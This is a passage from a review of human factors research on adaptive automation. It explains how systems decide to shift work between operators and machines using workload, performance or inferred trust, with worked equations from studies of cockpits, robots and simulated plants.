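Advance permission does not prevent false triggers, since a pilot may approve an action for use during overload and the system may then take it when the pilot is not overloaded. Miller and Dorneich therefore also suggest that the system can ask for approval before a change, announce the change before or after making it, and offer a quick way to undo it. Asking for approval best protects the operator's authority, but the operator may be too busy to answer. An announcement with a quick way to undo the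 change requires no response when the trigger is right, but an operator who misses the announcement may not realise that anything has changed.

They also noticed that researchers in the Augmented Cognition programme had rarely asked which of these arrangements to use. This may be because their systems mostly changed displays. Associates could operate the sensors, radios, flight controls and even weapons, with the pilot's permission, so their designers faced the question of authority much sooner.

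### Delegation, and the case for adaptable automation

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed delegation interfaces, which extend the idea of advance permission. The operator instructs the automation as a manager would instruct a capable subordinate, in as much detail as the situation requires. An operator in charge of three drones might tell them to search a valley and leave the rest to the software. If she had more time or less confidence in the software, she might also set the route, forbid flights below a certain height, and require her approval before the drones cross a river.

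A delegation interface is adaptable, because the operator decides how much to hand over. But she doesn't have to make each change by hand. She can set a rule in advance, such as "if I have not answered a radio call within twenty seconds, answer it for me", and the machine will follow it without waiting for her to choose the moment. Because she knows the trigger, she can tell why the machine answered a call.

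Giving instructions also takes effort. Bailey and colleagues found extra workload among people who pressed a button for help, which is evidence against systems that require a decision at every change. It is weaker evidence against delegation, because the operator can make the decision in a quiet period before the work becomes difficult, although she must then foresee what she will need. Miller and Dorneich cite Miller's earlier argument that automation cannot save any work without some loss of control, and that designers can only choose how to handle that loss.

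Gloria Calhoun of the Air Force Research Laboratory argued for operator control in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022). As a rule for ordinary work, her position fits the record of the associate programmes, where pilots tolerated mistakes they could correct and often refused systems they could not. It fits Auto-GCAS less well, because an adaptable version, which waited for the pilot to ask, could not help an unconscious pilot. The pilot can still turn the whole system off, so he controls whether it may act and gives up only the choice of when.

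### A robot that either side could switch

None of these systems directly shows what happens when the operator and the machine can both change the allocation at any time. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested this in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, using a small wheeled robot of the kind that might search a damaged building. In teleoperation the operator steered the robot with a joypad, and in autonomy it drove itself to a chosen point on a map. The operator could switch between these two levels of autonomy by pressing a button, and a program called the control switcher could also change the level.

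The trigger was a measure of performance. A planning program with an idealised map, free of noise and unexpected obstacles, continually calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The switcher subtracted the robot's actual speed to obtain an error, and then smoothed it:

new average = 0.06 × current error + 0.94 × old average

The researchers set the weight at 0.06 and the threshold at 0.07 metres a second. They replayed recordings of people who had switched levels themselves in an earlier experiment and chose the values that best reproduced those people's decisions, so the switcher imitated when operators tend to switch.

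Suppose the operator lets go of the joypad to do something else, and the robot stops. The error jumps to 0.1, the highest value the system allowed. Starting from zero, the average reaches 0.069 after 19 updates and 0.071 after 20, at which point the switcher would hand the driving to the robot. If the robot is only slightly slow, with a constant error of 0.05, the average never passes 0.05 and nothing happens. The researchers added an exception for a robot in reverse, since an operator who is backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the goal but should keep control. (The real switcher used overlapping categories of small, medium and large error instead of a single cut-off.)

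In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors, and at others the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. When operators shared the authority to switch control with the automation, they took 374 seconds on average, compared with 418 when only they could switch, and they rated the workload lower. But the 418-second average came from the same people's trials seven months earlier, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

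A third condition, in which only the machine could switch control, avoids this problem. The same people drove in it, and the researchers varied the order of the two new conditions. People took 392 seconds with the machine-only version, significantly longer than with shared authority, although they rated it as slightly less work. Being able to switch control themselves seems to have made them faster but required a little more effort.

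When operators shared authority with the machine, control changed 13.6 times per trial, and the machine started only 1.3 of those changes. When the machine alone decided, about three changes were enough. People who switched often when they had sole authority also switched often when they shared it, which suggests that switching reflected personal habit as much as the robot's performance. Even so, most participants told the researchers that they trusted the switcher to take over if necessary. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

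The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and for toy animals that represented victims, and marked what they found on a floor plan. This time everyone tried all three arrangements, in varying order so that practice would not favour any one of them.

| Who could change the level of autonomy | Time (seconds) | Workload | Changes per trial |
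|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366 | 38.9 | none |
| The operator | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| The operator and the switcher | 350 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch control modes themselves were significantly faster than those who could only steer. When both the operator and the machine could switch modes, times did not differ reliably from those in either of the other arrangements, but with twelve people the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

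Chiou and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict for control between the operator and the switcher. The switcher was designed on the assumption that an operator who was not heading for the goal had a problem. But some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or edged through a gap beside a box that was not on the map. The switcher detected the loss of speed and gave control to the robot, and the operators took it back to finish what they were doing. The switcher had to wait a couple of seconds after each change, which was too short to prevent a repeat.

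The counts fit this account. The switcher made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes and the operators made the other 11.7, more than the 9.1 they made when they had sole authority. Operators may well have made the extra changes to undo the switcher's decisions, though the researchers did not count reversals separately. Trials in which the switcher acted more often also took longer. Either the conflict slowed people down, or the switcher stepped in more often for people who were already slow.

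Neither robot experiment included a questionnaire on acceptance, so the evidence is the pattern of switching and what participants said afterwards. Many said they generally trusted the switcher because they had seen it switch sensibly, but they also felt restricted and found it intrusive at times. The announcements probably added to this, since each change came with a spoken message and the alarm that signals engine failure in an aircraft. Some participants thought the switcher was redundant because pressing the button themselves was easy enough. The researchers propose switchers that take more account of what the operator is trying to do and give clearer reasons for each change.

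## Why did trust become a candidate trigger?

The operators who took control back from Chiou and colleagues' switcher decided for themselves how much the robot should do. Researchers had tried to predict such decisions since the 1980s, often with simulated factories in which operators could turn the automation on or off. To explain the decisions, experimenters measured operators' trust and compared it with how they divided the work, but they left the division to the operators. Researchers later proposed that a machine should divide the work according to trust.

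Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, credit Thomas Sheridan with the idea that trust might shape how people deal with machines, as it shapes how they deal with each other. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. These controllers save no work if operators leave them off, so industry had a practical reason to find out what made operators turn them on.

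### Muir's simulated dairy

Muir based her theory on research about relationships between people. In her account, trust in a machine can come from predictability (the machine acts consistently), dependability (the operator can rely on it as a whole) or faith (the operator expects it to cope with situations that haven't arisen yet). She expected predictability to matter most at first and faith to matter most only after long experience.

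Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and describes the operator's job. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve, which in her version sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, hotter milk to waste, and cooler milk back to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, either by typing commands to set the pump rate or by switching the pump to an automatic mode that matches the rate of the incoming milk.

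Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. When operators distrusted it, they did the job by hand. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. A single trust score for a whole cockpit or robot could therefore hide an operator's distrust of one part.

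The correlation between trust and use alone cannot show that trust causes use, because people may also come to trust a pump by using it. Muir and Moray nevertheless concluded that trust ratings could help "predict and optimize the dynamic allocation of functions". Their conclusion contains the idea of a trust trigger, although their experiments did not test one.

The 1996 data contradicted the order Muir expected: faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. In Jieun Lee's study of 12 male students, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor, although the two replications share a lead author and a plant. Researchers have therefore agreed more on the link between trust and use than on what trust consists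 of.

### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray used the same kind of plant to work out how trust changes from one period to the next. They introduced faults that made the plant depart from the operator's settings by about 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, and asked operators to rate their trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation that Lee and Moray published in 1992. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

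trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The four fault sizes are coded as 1 to 4. Each period lasted six minutes.

Suppose an operator keeps performance at 80 throughout. Without faults, her trust settles at 9.1. If the largest fault occurs for one period, her trust drops to 6.2, even though she has compensated for the fault. It returns to 8.6 in the next period, then takes several more to approach its old level. If the fault continues instead, her trust sinks towards 5.0. The equation is less reliable at the extremes, since perfect performance without faults would give a trust rating of 11.4 out of 10.

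Trust alone did not explain who used the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments. The second added operators' confidence in their own manual control, and a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third replicated this with different faults and showed that the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

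Lee and Moray published the allocation equation in 1994. In Raeth and Reising's version, it has this form:

automatic share now = a × previous share + b × (trust − self-confidence) + c × individual bias + random variation

All the quantities are percentages, and the weights differ between operators. For a pilot who relies heavily on his own judgment, Raeth and Reising set a at 0.1, b at 0.8 and c at 0.1, with a neutral bias of 50 and no random variation. With these values, an operator with trust of 80 and self-confidence of 30 leaves 50 per cent of the work to the machine. If a fault cuts trust to 50, the share falls to 26 per cent in the next period and 24 per cent in the period after that.

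A colleague whose trust in the machine is also 80, but whose self-confidence is 70, settles at only 14 per cent use. A nervous beginner with trust of 50 and self-confidence of 10 settles at 41 per cent, almost three times as much, despite trusting the machine much less. A system that measured only trust would wrongly predict that the colleague uses the machine more.

### The preference for manual control

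According to Bailey and colleagues, operators preferred manual control in early studies by Lee and Moray (1992) and Victor Riley (1994). The subtraction in the equation suggests one reason, since trust adds to the machine's share only when it exceeds self-confidence. With the weights above, an operator whose trust equals her self-confidence would leave only about 6 per cent of the work to the machine. Raeth and Reising chose those weights for a demonstration, so the figure illustrates the preference but does not explain it.

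The preference may also have weakened since then. Jieun Lee repeated the pasteuriser task with engineering students, who used the automatic pump more than the original participants had. She attributes the change to the spread of automation in everyday life.

Riley also thought that the danger of the situation or the operator's workload might influence the choice to use automation more than trust does. He pointed out to Raeth and Reising that failure and recovery may have unequal effects. A pilot who can do the task by hand and uses the automation mainly to save effort will turn it off quickly when it fails and turn it back on slowly when it recovers.

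Later evidence on workload is mixed. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research on automation that people turn on and off themselves. This research suggests that trust and self-confidence together affect the decision, while task difficulty and the automation's accuracy do not. If so, people don't reliably turn to automation when their work gets harder, which further supports Rouse's view that the aid should start the change.

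In two simulated process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. The relationship between trust and task allocation had the same form for both but was weaker with human partners. Operators who lose trust may therefore take more work away from a machine than from a colleague.

### A proposal to divide cockpit work by trust

Raeth and Reising proposed using trust to control the allocation of work as well as to explain it. Reising's 1985 cockpit had responded only to workload. By 1998 he and Raeth also wanted the automation to predict how much work the pilot would be willing to hand over, so that it could adjust the division "without exceeding the pilot's comfort level with the automation". They expected designers to combine this prediction with workload estimates and NASA's brainwave loop.

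They combined Lee and Moray's two equations and extended them for combat. Because danger affects a pilot's choices, they calculated it as the probability of a hazardous event multiplied by the probability that the event injures or kills someone. They then set the pilot's self-confidence at 100 minus the percentage of danger. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, danger is 45 per cent and self-confidence is 55.

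They ran the model on an imaginary three-hour ground-attack mission in which the pilot's decision aid failed shortly after he reached the target area and again as he left it. The model predicted that an experienced pilot would leave 29 per cent of the work to the automation during the first failure and 14 per cent during the second. For an inexperienced pilot, whom they expected to doubt his own ability more, it predicted 41 per cent and then 34 per cent.

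These figures come only from the equations and assumptions, because no pilot took part. Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Raeth and Reising applied an equation for six-minute periods in a dairy to a mission divided into twelve-second steps. They also assumed that danger always reduces self-confidence, which would make pilots hand over more to a working aid. Yet they quote Riley's finding that people may rely less on automation when errors would have serious consequences and the automation has already proved unreliable. Moray suggested to them that the pilot's perception of danger matters more than the danger itself, citing mountaineers, who often have accidents on the way down, when they feel the worst is over.

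### Two triggers with opposite answers

A workload trigger estimates whether the operator needs help, and a trust trigger estimates whether the operator will accept it from the machine. In Raeth and Reising's mission, the two would change the automation in opposite directions. Workload is highest over the target, where the pilot has to fly precisely, release weapons on time and deal with enemy defences, and the decision aid also fails there. A workload trigger would hand more tasks to the automation at that point, while a trigger that followed the predicted trust would cut the automation's share to 29 per cent or less.

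The same conflict could arise with a search robot. Suppose an operator is steering it through rubble while answering the radio and marking victims on a map. The robot drove into a wall ten minutes ago, so she doesn't trust it to steer. Her heart rate and missed radio calls indicate overload, so a workload trigger would switch the robot to autonomous driving, whereas a trust trigger would let her keep steering. The table shows what each trigger would do in four situations, assuming that the trust trigger gives the machine more work when the operator trusts it more.

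| Operator | Workload trigger | Trust trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded, trusts the machine | More automation | More automation |
| Overloaded, distrusts the machine | More automation | Less automation |
| Has too little to do, trusts the machine | Less automation | More automation |
| Has too little to do, distrusts the machine | Less automation | Less automation |

When a workload trigger gives the robot control, it may help the overloaded operator less than intended. She can take the controls back at once, as some of Chiou and colleagues' participants did. If she leaves the robot in control but doesn't trust it, she will probably keep checking on it. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more frequently when they didn't trust it. The handover would then replace some of her steering with supervision.

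Leaving her the joypad doesn't solve her problem either, because she still has three jobs and can do only two. Raeth and Reising noted that workload can exceed what a pilot can handle. They estimated that one pilot flying the whole mission of an F-15E, a two-seat fighter, would reach 160 per cent workload. They suggested giving the automation a minimum share of the work, however little the pilot trusted it.

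Neither signal shows whether the robot is fit to drive. If its sensor is still broken, the operator is right to distrust it, and autonomous mode could drive it into another wall. If the robot merely slipped on loose stones, she is refusing help that would work. To resolve the conflict between the triggers, a designer needs a separate estimate of the robot's competence in the current situation.

In the third row, the operator already has too little to do. A pilot who trusts the autopilot on a quiet flight would lose his remaining tasks under the trust trigger. He might also fail to notice a fault, since Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation less as they trust it more. A designer might prefer the reverse rule here and give him work back when his trust is high. High trust can therefore be a reason for either more automation or less, whereas high workload nearly always calls for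 relief.

### Trust in automation that adapts by itself

In the dairy experiments, operators chose when to use the automation. Their trust might change in different ways when the machine makes that choice. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that could change its own level and make decisions when time was short. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, as in the earlier work, but also when the operator disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right.

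Itoh and colleagues then looked at cases in which the automation carried out safety actions without allowing the operator to intervene. Trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but occasionally wrong, as real systems are. They concluded that operators need to understand the situation to accept such automation. The result also complicates using trust as a trigger, because a drop in trust may reflect the operator's misreading of events.

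The same three researchers published a paper in 2000 on adaptive automation, trust and self-confidence in managing urgent faults. Jieun Lee cites it, along with Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, to support the view that self-confidence may affect trust.

Researchers in this period treated trust more as a concern about adaptive automation than as a way to control it. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) defines the field by its criteria for reallocating tasks, which he lists as changes in the environment, demands on the operator and the operator's performance. He discusses trust separately, among the benefits and drawbacks.

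In 2011, Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman still treated trust as an outcome and task load as the trigger. People in their experiment supervised several simulated air and ground robots with an automatic aid for recognising targets. They reported more trust and self-confidence, and less workload, when the aid came on only under heavy task load than when it was always on.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined workload, fatigue and trust as possible predictors of how well people in simulated air traffic control would take over when the automation failed. They argue that most earlier triggers react to strain or declining performance after it appears. They prefer to turn automation on or off according to how well the operator is likely to manage without it. Their use of trust concerns the operator's readiness to take over, whereas Raeth and Reising's concerns her willingness to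 hand over control.

### Do workload and trust move together?

If more autonomy always lowered workload and raised trust by matching amounts, designers could measure whichever was easier. In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested how autonomy, workload and trust are related. In ten-second trials, twenty-four people guided a robotic arm in the next room along a curving path on a screen, and tapped a rhythm from memory on the space bar as they steered.

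The robot and the operator steered at the same time, and the software blended their commands:

commanded position = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × operator's position

γ is the level of autonomy, which was 0 or 0.2 in the low condition and 0.6 or 0.8 in the high condition. If the operator's hand is 10 centimetres off the path and the robot's own command is on it, the arm aims 8 centimetres off the path at a γ of 0.2 and 2 centimetres off at 0.8.

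Participants reported less workload on the NASA-TLX and more trust under high autonomy, but the objective measures of workload, tapping accuracy and a pupil measure, did not differ clearly between the conditions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different aspects of workload, partly because they cover different lengths of time. The discrepancy is awkward for designers because an automatic trigger needs a continuous signal, and only the questionnaire showed lower workload.

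Pan and colleagues also looked at whether the link between workload and trust depended on the level of autonomy, but found no clear evidence that it did. There was only a visible trend. Under high autonomy, people who reported more workload seemed to trust the robot less, while under low autonomy trust stayed about the same whatever the workload. The researchers conclude that designers should treat workload and trust as distinct when they vary a robot's autonomy.

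That conclusion is sensible, but the study gives it limited support. Twenty-four people are few for detecting an interaction, so the trend may be real. The reported statistics also treat the 48 data points as independent, although each person contributed two. Trust was higher when tracking was more accurate (a correlation of −0.56 between trust and error), but high autonomy improved the tracking by design. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have liked a robot that performed well. A robot that made mistakes could have reduced both their workload and their trust.

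The study fixed the level of autonomy in each round, so it did not test a trigger, but it does suggest how one might behave. If more autonomy raises trust, and the system responds to higher trust with still more autonomy, the result is positive feedback, which NASA's researchers deliberately used as the bad rule. An operator who begins with doubts would keep most of the control and see little of what the robot can do, so her doubts could last. With an error-prone robot, the same rule would tend to correct itself, because more autonomy would expose more mistakes and lower her trust.

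## How do current systems infer trust and act on it?

Asking an operator every minute how much she trusts a robot would interrupt her work, so recent systems use inferred trust, a running estimate that the machine computes from behaviour, performance or bodily signals. In trust-triggered allocation, the system uses that estimate to change its level of autonomy or to choose who acts next. Raeth and Reising's cockpit model calculated an imaginary pilot's trust from equations alone, but a working system also has to revise its estimate based on what its particular operator does.

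### The first trust-seeking robots

*OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) estimated trust in teams where a robot works by itself and a human supervisor occasionally takes over. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), added a robot that responds to the estimate. The robots used a camera to follow boundaries in the landscape, such as a coastline. The aim, according to *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, was a robot that adapts its behaviour to need fewer interventions and gain more trust.

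OPTIMo stands for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. Its evidence includes the robot's performance, the supervisor's actions, and her occasional reports that she has gained or lost trust. The program divides the interaction into short windows of time and the trust scale into bins, and it keeps a probability for each bin. Between windows it spreads some probability to neighbouring bins, since trust may have drifted. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new evidence:

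new probability of a trust level ∝ old probability × chance of the observed behaviour at that level

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program gives low trust a probability of 20 per cent, medium trust 50 per cent and high trust 30 per cent. The supervisor then takes over. If she does this in 60 per cent of windows when her trust is low, 30 per cent when it is medium and 10 per cent when it is high, multiplying each probability by the matching takeover rate gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their total of 0.30 gives new probabilities of 40, 50 and 10 per cent. One takeover has doubled the probability of low trust, but medium trust is still the most likely, which is sensible because people sometimes take over from robots they trust.

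Xu fitted the model to each supervisor separately and reports that it predicted trust more accurately than several existing techniques.

When the supervisor's trust fell, a program called Trust-Aware Conservative Control made the robot move more cautiously to restore good teamwork. The trigger changed the robot's behavior but left the division of work to the supervisor, who could still take over. Xu tested the program on a simulated drone and then with people riding in an electric vehicle, and reports that trust-seeking robots made the teams more efficient.

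### Reading trust from a stream of commands

An operator who directs robots remotely may leave no evidence of her trust except the messages she sends. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, inferred trust from the timing of such messages alone.

They built a computer game in which the player and two robots rescue earthquake victims from several buildings. Only the player can treat the injured, while only the robots can carry them, put out fires and detect a gas leak that will eventually cause an explosion. The player can ask a robot what it is doing or order it to a building. If the order conflicts with the robot's own plan, the robot can obey or reply that it has to go somewhere else first.

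Li and Zhang used a relational event model, a method from the study of social networks that predicts how often each member of a group will contact each other member. In their game, the main equation has four terms:

rate of a message = base rate × exp(θ₁ × inertia + θ₂ × reciprocity + θ₃ × command + θ₄ × trust)

Inertia measures how often the sender has sent this kind of message to the same receiver, and reciprocity measures how often the receiver has written to the sender. Command is 1 if the sender is human and 0 otherwise. The weights (θ) describe the habits of a particular team. For example, if θ₄ is negative, a player who trusts a robot sends it fewer messages.

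To find the weights, Li and Zhang had each player practise with one robot that usually obeyed conflicting orders and another that usually refused them. Players then rated their trust in each robot from 1 to 10. The program chose the weights that best explained the player's messages, given those ratings. During the game, it kept the weights fixed and inferred trust from new messages, using the same rule as OPTIMo.

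Suppose a player sends a robot an average of 0.5 messages a minute when she trusts it and 1.5 when she doesn't. The program estimates a 70 per cent chance that she trusts the robot. If she sends three messages in the next two minutes, that probability falls to 39 per cent. If she sends none, it rises to 95 per cent. Silence is strong evidence of trust in this model, although a player might also be silent because she is busy treating a victim.

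### Should autonomy simply follow trust?

Li and Zhang define a robot's level of autonomy as 1 minus the probability that it obeys an order that conflicts with its own reasoning. The simplest rule makes this proportional to trust:

level of autonomy ∝ estimated trust

If a robot's probability of refusing a conflicting order equals its operator's trust, a robot whose operator's trust is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 refuses 80 per cent of such orders. The trust estimate is normally the average of the probability distribution over trust levels. Li and Zhang suggest a more cautious value where safety is critical, which gives more weight to the possibility that trust is low.

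The rule exists because people tend to accept more autonomy from robots they trust. But Li and Zhang argue against relying on it alone. Suppose a new player doubts the robots and orders one to collect a victim, but the robot has detected gas building up next door. Under the rule, the robot will probably obey, and the gas may explode. The player will also have to keep giving orders, which adds to her work, and the robot will have little chance to show good judgment.

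Their solution divides teamwork into stable periods and short periods of upheaval, an idea taken from evolutionary biology. In stable periods, the robots' autonomy depends on trust. At the start of a mission, or after something has damaged trust, the robots also try to build trust. They can explain a decision, ask the player to confirm it, state how confident they are, or apologise. A robot that wants to ignore an order might tell her the estimated probability of an explosion, so that she can judge the reason.

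Sixteen students played with this system and with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at the trust level each player had reported after practice. Li and Zhang counted a mission as successful if it ended without an explosion. The success rate with the new system was almost 100 per cent, significantly higher than with fixed autonomy, and players sent fewer commands. Mission times did not differ, but Li and Zhang timed only successful missions. All 16 players preferred the new system, though two suggested that a manual override would still be needed.

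The result is better evidence for the new robots' whole design than for the trust trigger alone. Only the new robots tried to repair trust, so their explanations may have produced much of the benefit. The comparison robots were also at a disadvantage. Players tended to begin with little trust, and a robot fixed at that level would keep obeying bad orders even after the player came to trust it.

### Mixing human and robot control

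When an operator's goals conflict with a robot's, the two can also share control. Chiou and colleagues' switcher gave the robot full control whenever the operator seemed to be struggling, and some operators kept taking control back. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024), by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Liverpool, instead varies the degree of automation continuously as a mobile robot drives.

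The trust in this system is bidirectional. The controller keeps one estimate of the operator's trust in the robot and another of how far the robot should trust the operator. Several kinds of evidence feed these estimates, and a Kalman filter updates them. In its simplest form, the filter combines a prediction with a noisy observation:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (observation − prediction)

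If the filter predicts trust of 0.6, the latest observation indicates 0.8 and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.65. The filter sets a lower gain when observations are noisier, so a single odd joystick movement has little effect.

To act on the two estimates, the controller plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. Trust changes the weights in this calculation, and those weights change the degree of automation. In terms of Pan and colleagues' blending formula, this controller can use values of γ between 0 and 1, whereas a switch allows only 0 or 1. An operator who steers towards an interesting object might feel the robot give way gradually, instead of losing or regaining control all at once.

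In a navigation task with twenty participants, workload was 14.3 per cent lower and usability scores were 9.9 per cent higher with the controller than with binary switching. These gains are encouraging, but they may come from blending the commands smoothly rather than from estimating trust, and a comparison with binary switching cannot separate the two effects.

### A robot that asks for help

Vaibhav Srivastava's group at Michigan State University studied a simpler choice, in which a robot either does the next job alone or asks its supervisor to do it. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) gives enough detail to follow the whole calculation from behaviour to action.

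Their simulated robot uses an arm to collect objects from grocery shelves. An object is hard if something blocks the direct path to it, and easy otherwise. If the robot asks for help, the supervisor collects the object with a joystick. If it starts without asking, she can let it continue, or interrupt and collect the object herself. The team gets 3 points when the robot succeeds alone, 1 when it asks for help, and none when she interrupts, and it loses 4 when the robot fails. The robot succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones.

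In this model the supervisor's trust is either high or low, and the robot can't observe it directly. To estimate how each event changes trust and how trust affects interruptions, the researchers recruited 39 students and discarded data from six who didn't pay attention or couldn't follow the instructions. The other 33 each supervised 71 attempts, during which the robot asked for help at random. An algorithm then found the probabilities that best explained their behaviour.

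The model estimates that 82 per cent of supervisors started with high trust. Supervisors nearly always let the robot continue with easy objects, whether their trust was high or low. With hard objects, they let it continue 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. The table shows how trust changed after each event.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
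|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds with an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Robot fails with an easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Robot asks for help with an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Robot succeeds with a hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Robot fails with a hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Robot asks for help with a hard object | 100% | 13% |

An interruption has the same effect in the model as a failure, because the supervisor presumably expected one.

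The robot summarises its knowledge as one number, the probability that trust is high. After each object, it takes the two percentages for the latest event and computes:

new probability = (chance that high trust stays high) × old probability + (chance that low trust becomes high) × (1 − old probability)

Suppose the probability starts at 0.82 and the robot drops a hard object. The new probability is 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18, or 0.57. If the robot asks for help with the next hard object, the probability rises to 0.57 + 0.13 × 0.43, or 0.63. Easy successes in between don't change it. After four requests, the probability reaches 0.75. If the robot then tries a hard object alone and succeeds, the probability jumps to 0.91.

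### Where the threshold comes from

Mangalindan and colleagues turned this probability into an action using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The program starts with the expected score for the next object. It then adds the value of the situation that each action is likely to lead to, discounting future points by 1 per cent per object, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing much. Under the resulting rule, the robot always tries easy objects alone, but tries hard ones alone only if the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

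A simpler calculation gives almost the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot continue with a hard object, the expected score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points. A request always earns 1 point. Trying is better than requesting only if the chance that she lets it continue is above 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. That chance is 43 per cent when trust is low and 94 per cent when it is high, so it reaches 80 per cent when the probability of high trust is 0.725.

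Planning further ahead seems to add very little here, even though the method is meant to account for future trust. When trust is low, a request has an estimated 13 per cent chance of restoring it, while an attempt has about a 29 per cent chance because a success with a hard object repairs trust so well. When trust is high, a request never damages it, but an attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so. These effects nearly cancel at the threshold, where the probability of high trust would be about 0.77 after a request and 0.74 after an attempt.

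Mangalindan and colleagues interpret the requests partly as a way to build trust, since the supervisor may think the robot is being careful. That is plausible, but the 13 per cent estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect. A request more clearly helps by avoiding an interruption, which earns nothing.

By the same arithmetic, trust should affect the decision only when the robot's success rate with hard objects is between about 72 and 90 per cent. Below that range, the robot should ask for help even when trust is high, and above it, the robot should try even when trust is low. The experiment's rate of 75 per cent is near the bottom of the range. A trust trigger therefore still depends on a good estimate of the robot's competence, which the experimenters didn't need because they had set the success rate themselves.

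Mangalindan and colleagues tested their robot against one that used the average interruption rate and ignored trust. Supervisors in the first experiment had interrupted 18.5 per cent of attempts at hard objects, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average. Because this was only slightly more than the 1 point for a request, but still more, the comparison robot never asked.

Twenty new participants worked with both robots in random order, and the analysis included 18 of them. Each robot was tested with 20 easy and 20 hard objects. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. The trust-aware robot collected more objects alone and was interrupted less. It also scored higher on a trust questionnaire, with an average of 50.7 compared with 44.9 for the other robot.

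The difference of 15 points is statistically strong, but it is larger than the model can explain. On the model's assumptions, the comparison robot should average about 76 points. No robot with these success rates could average more than about 81, even with a supervisor who never interrupted, so the advantage should have been at most about 5 points. Luck may have contributed, since one failure instead of a success lowers the score by 7 points. Supervisors may also have learned to interrupt when a failure was coming, which the model doesn't include.

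### A supervisor with a second job

The grocery supervisors only had to watch the robot, which is not how people usually work. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) therefore gave supervisors a second task, keeping the mouse pointer inside a moving ball. The 11 participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every object.

In this version trust is a number on a continuous scale:

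trust next = 0.92 × trust now + effect of the latest event + random variation

The effect is +0.78 when the robot succeeds with a hard object, −0.43 when it fails, +0.52 when it asks for help with one, and −0.12 when the supervisor interrupts. If trust is 7, a success raises it to about 7.2, a failure lowers it to 6.0, and a request for help leaves it at almost 7.0. Repeated requests would bring trust towards 6.5, because 0.52/(1 − 0.92) is 6.5. In this model, asking for help therefore raises trust that is below 6.5 and slightly lowers trust that is above it.

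A second equation predicts whether the supervisor will let the robot continue with a hard object. It uses her trust and her engagement in the ball task, which is roughly her tracking score divided by ten:

chance of letting it continue = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)))

With trust of 7 and engagement of 8, the chance is 87 per cent. If trust drops to 3, it falls to 75 per cent. If engagement drops to 4 instead, it falls to 57 per cent, presumably because she is watching the robot rather than tracking the ball. The equation helps separate trust from reliance, since a supervisor absorbed in the ball may leave the robot alone without trusting it much. It omits her confidence in her own joystick skills, which John Lee and Neville Moray had subtracted from trust to predict who would use the automation.

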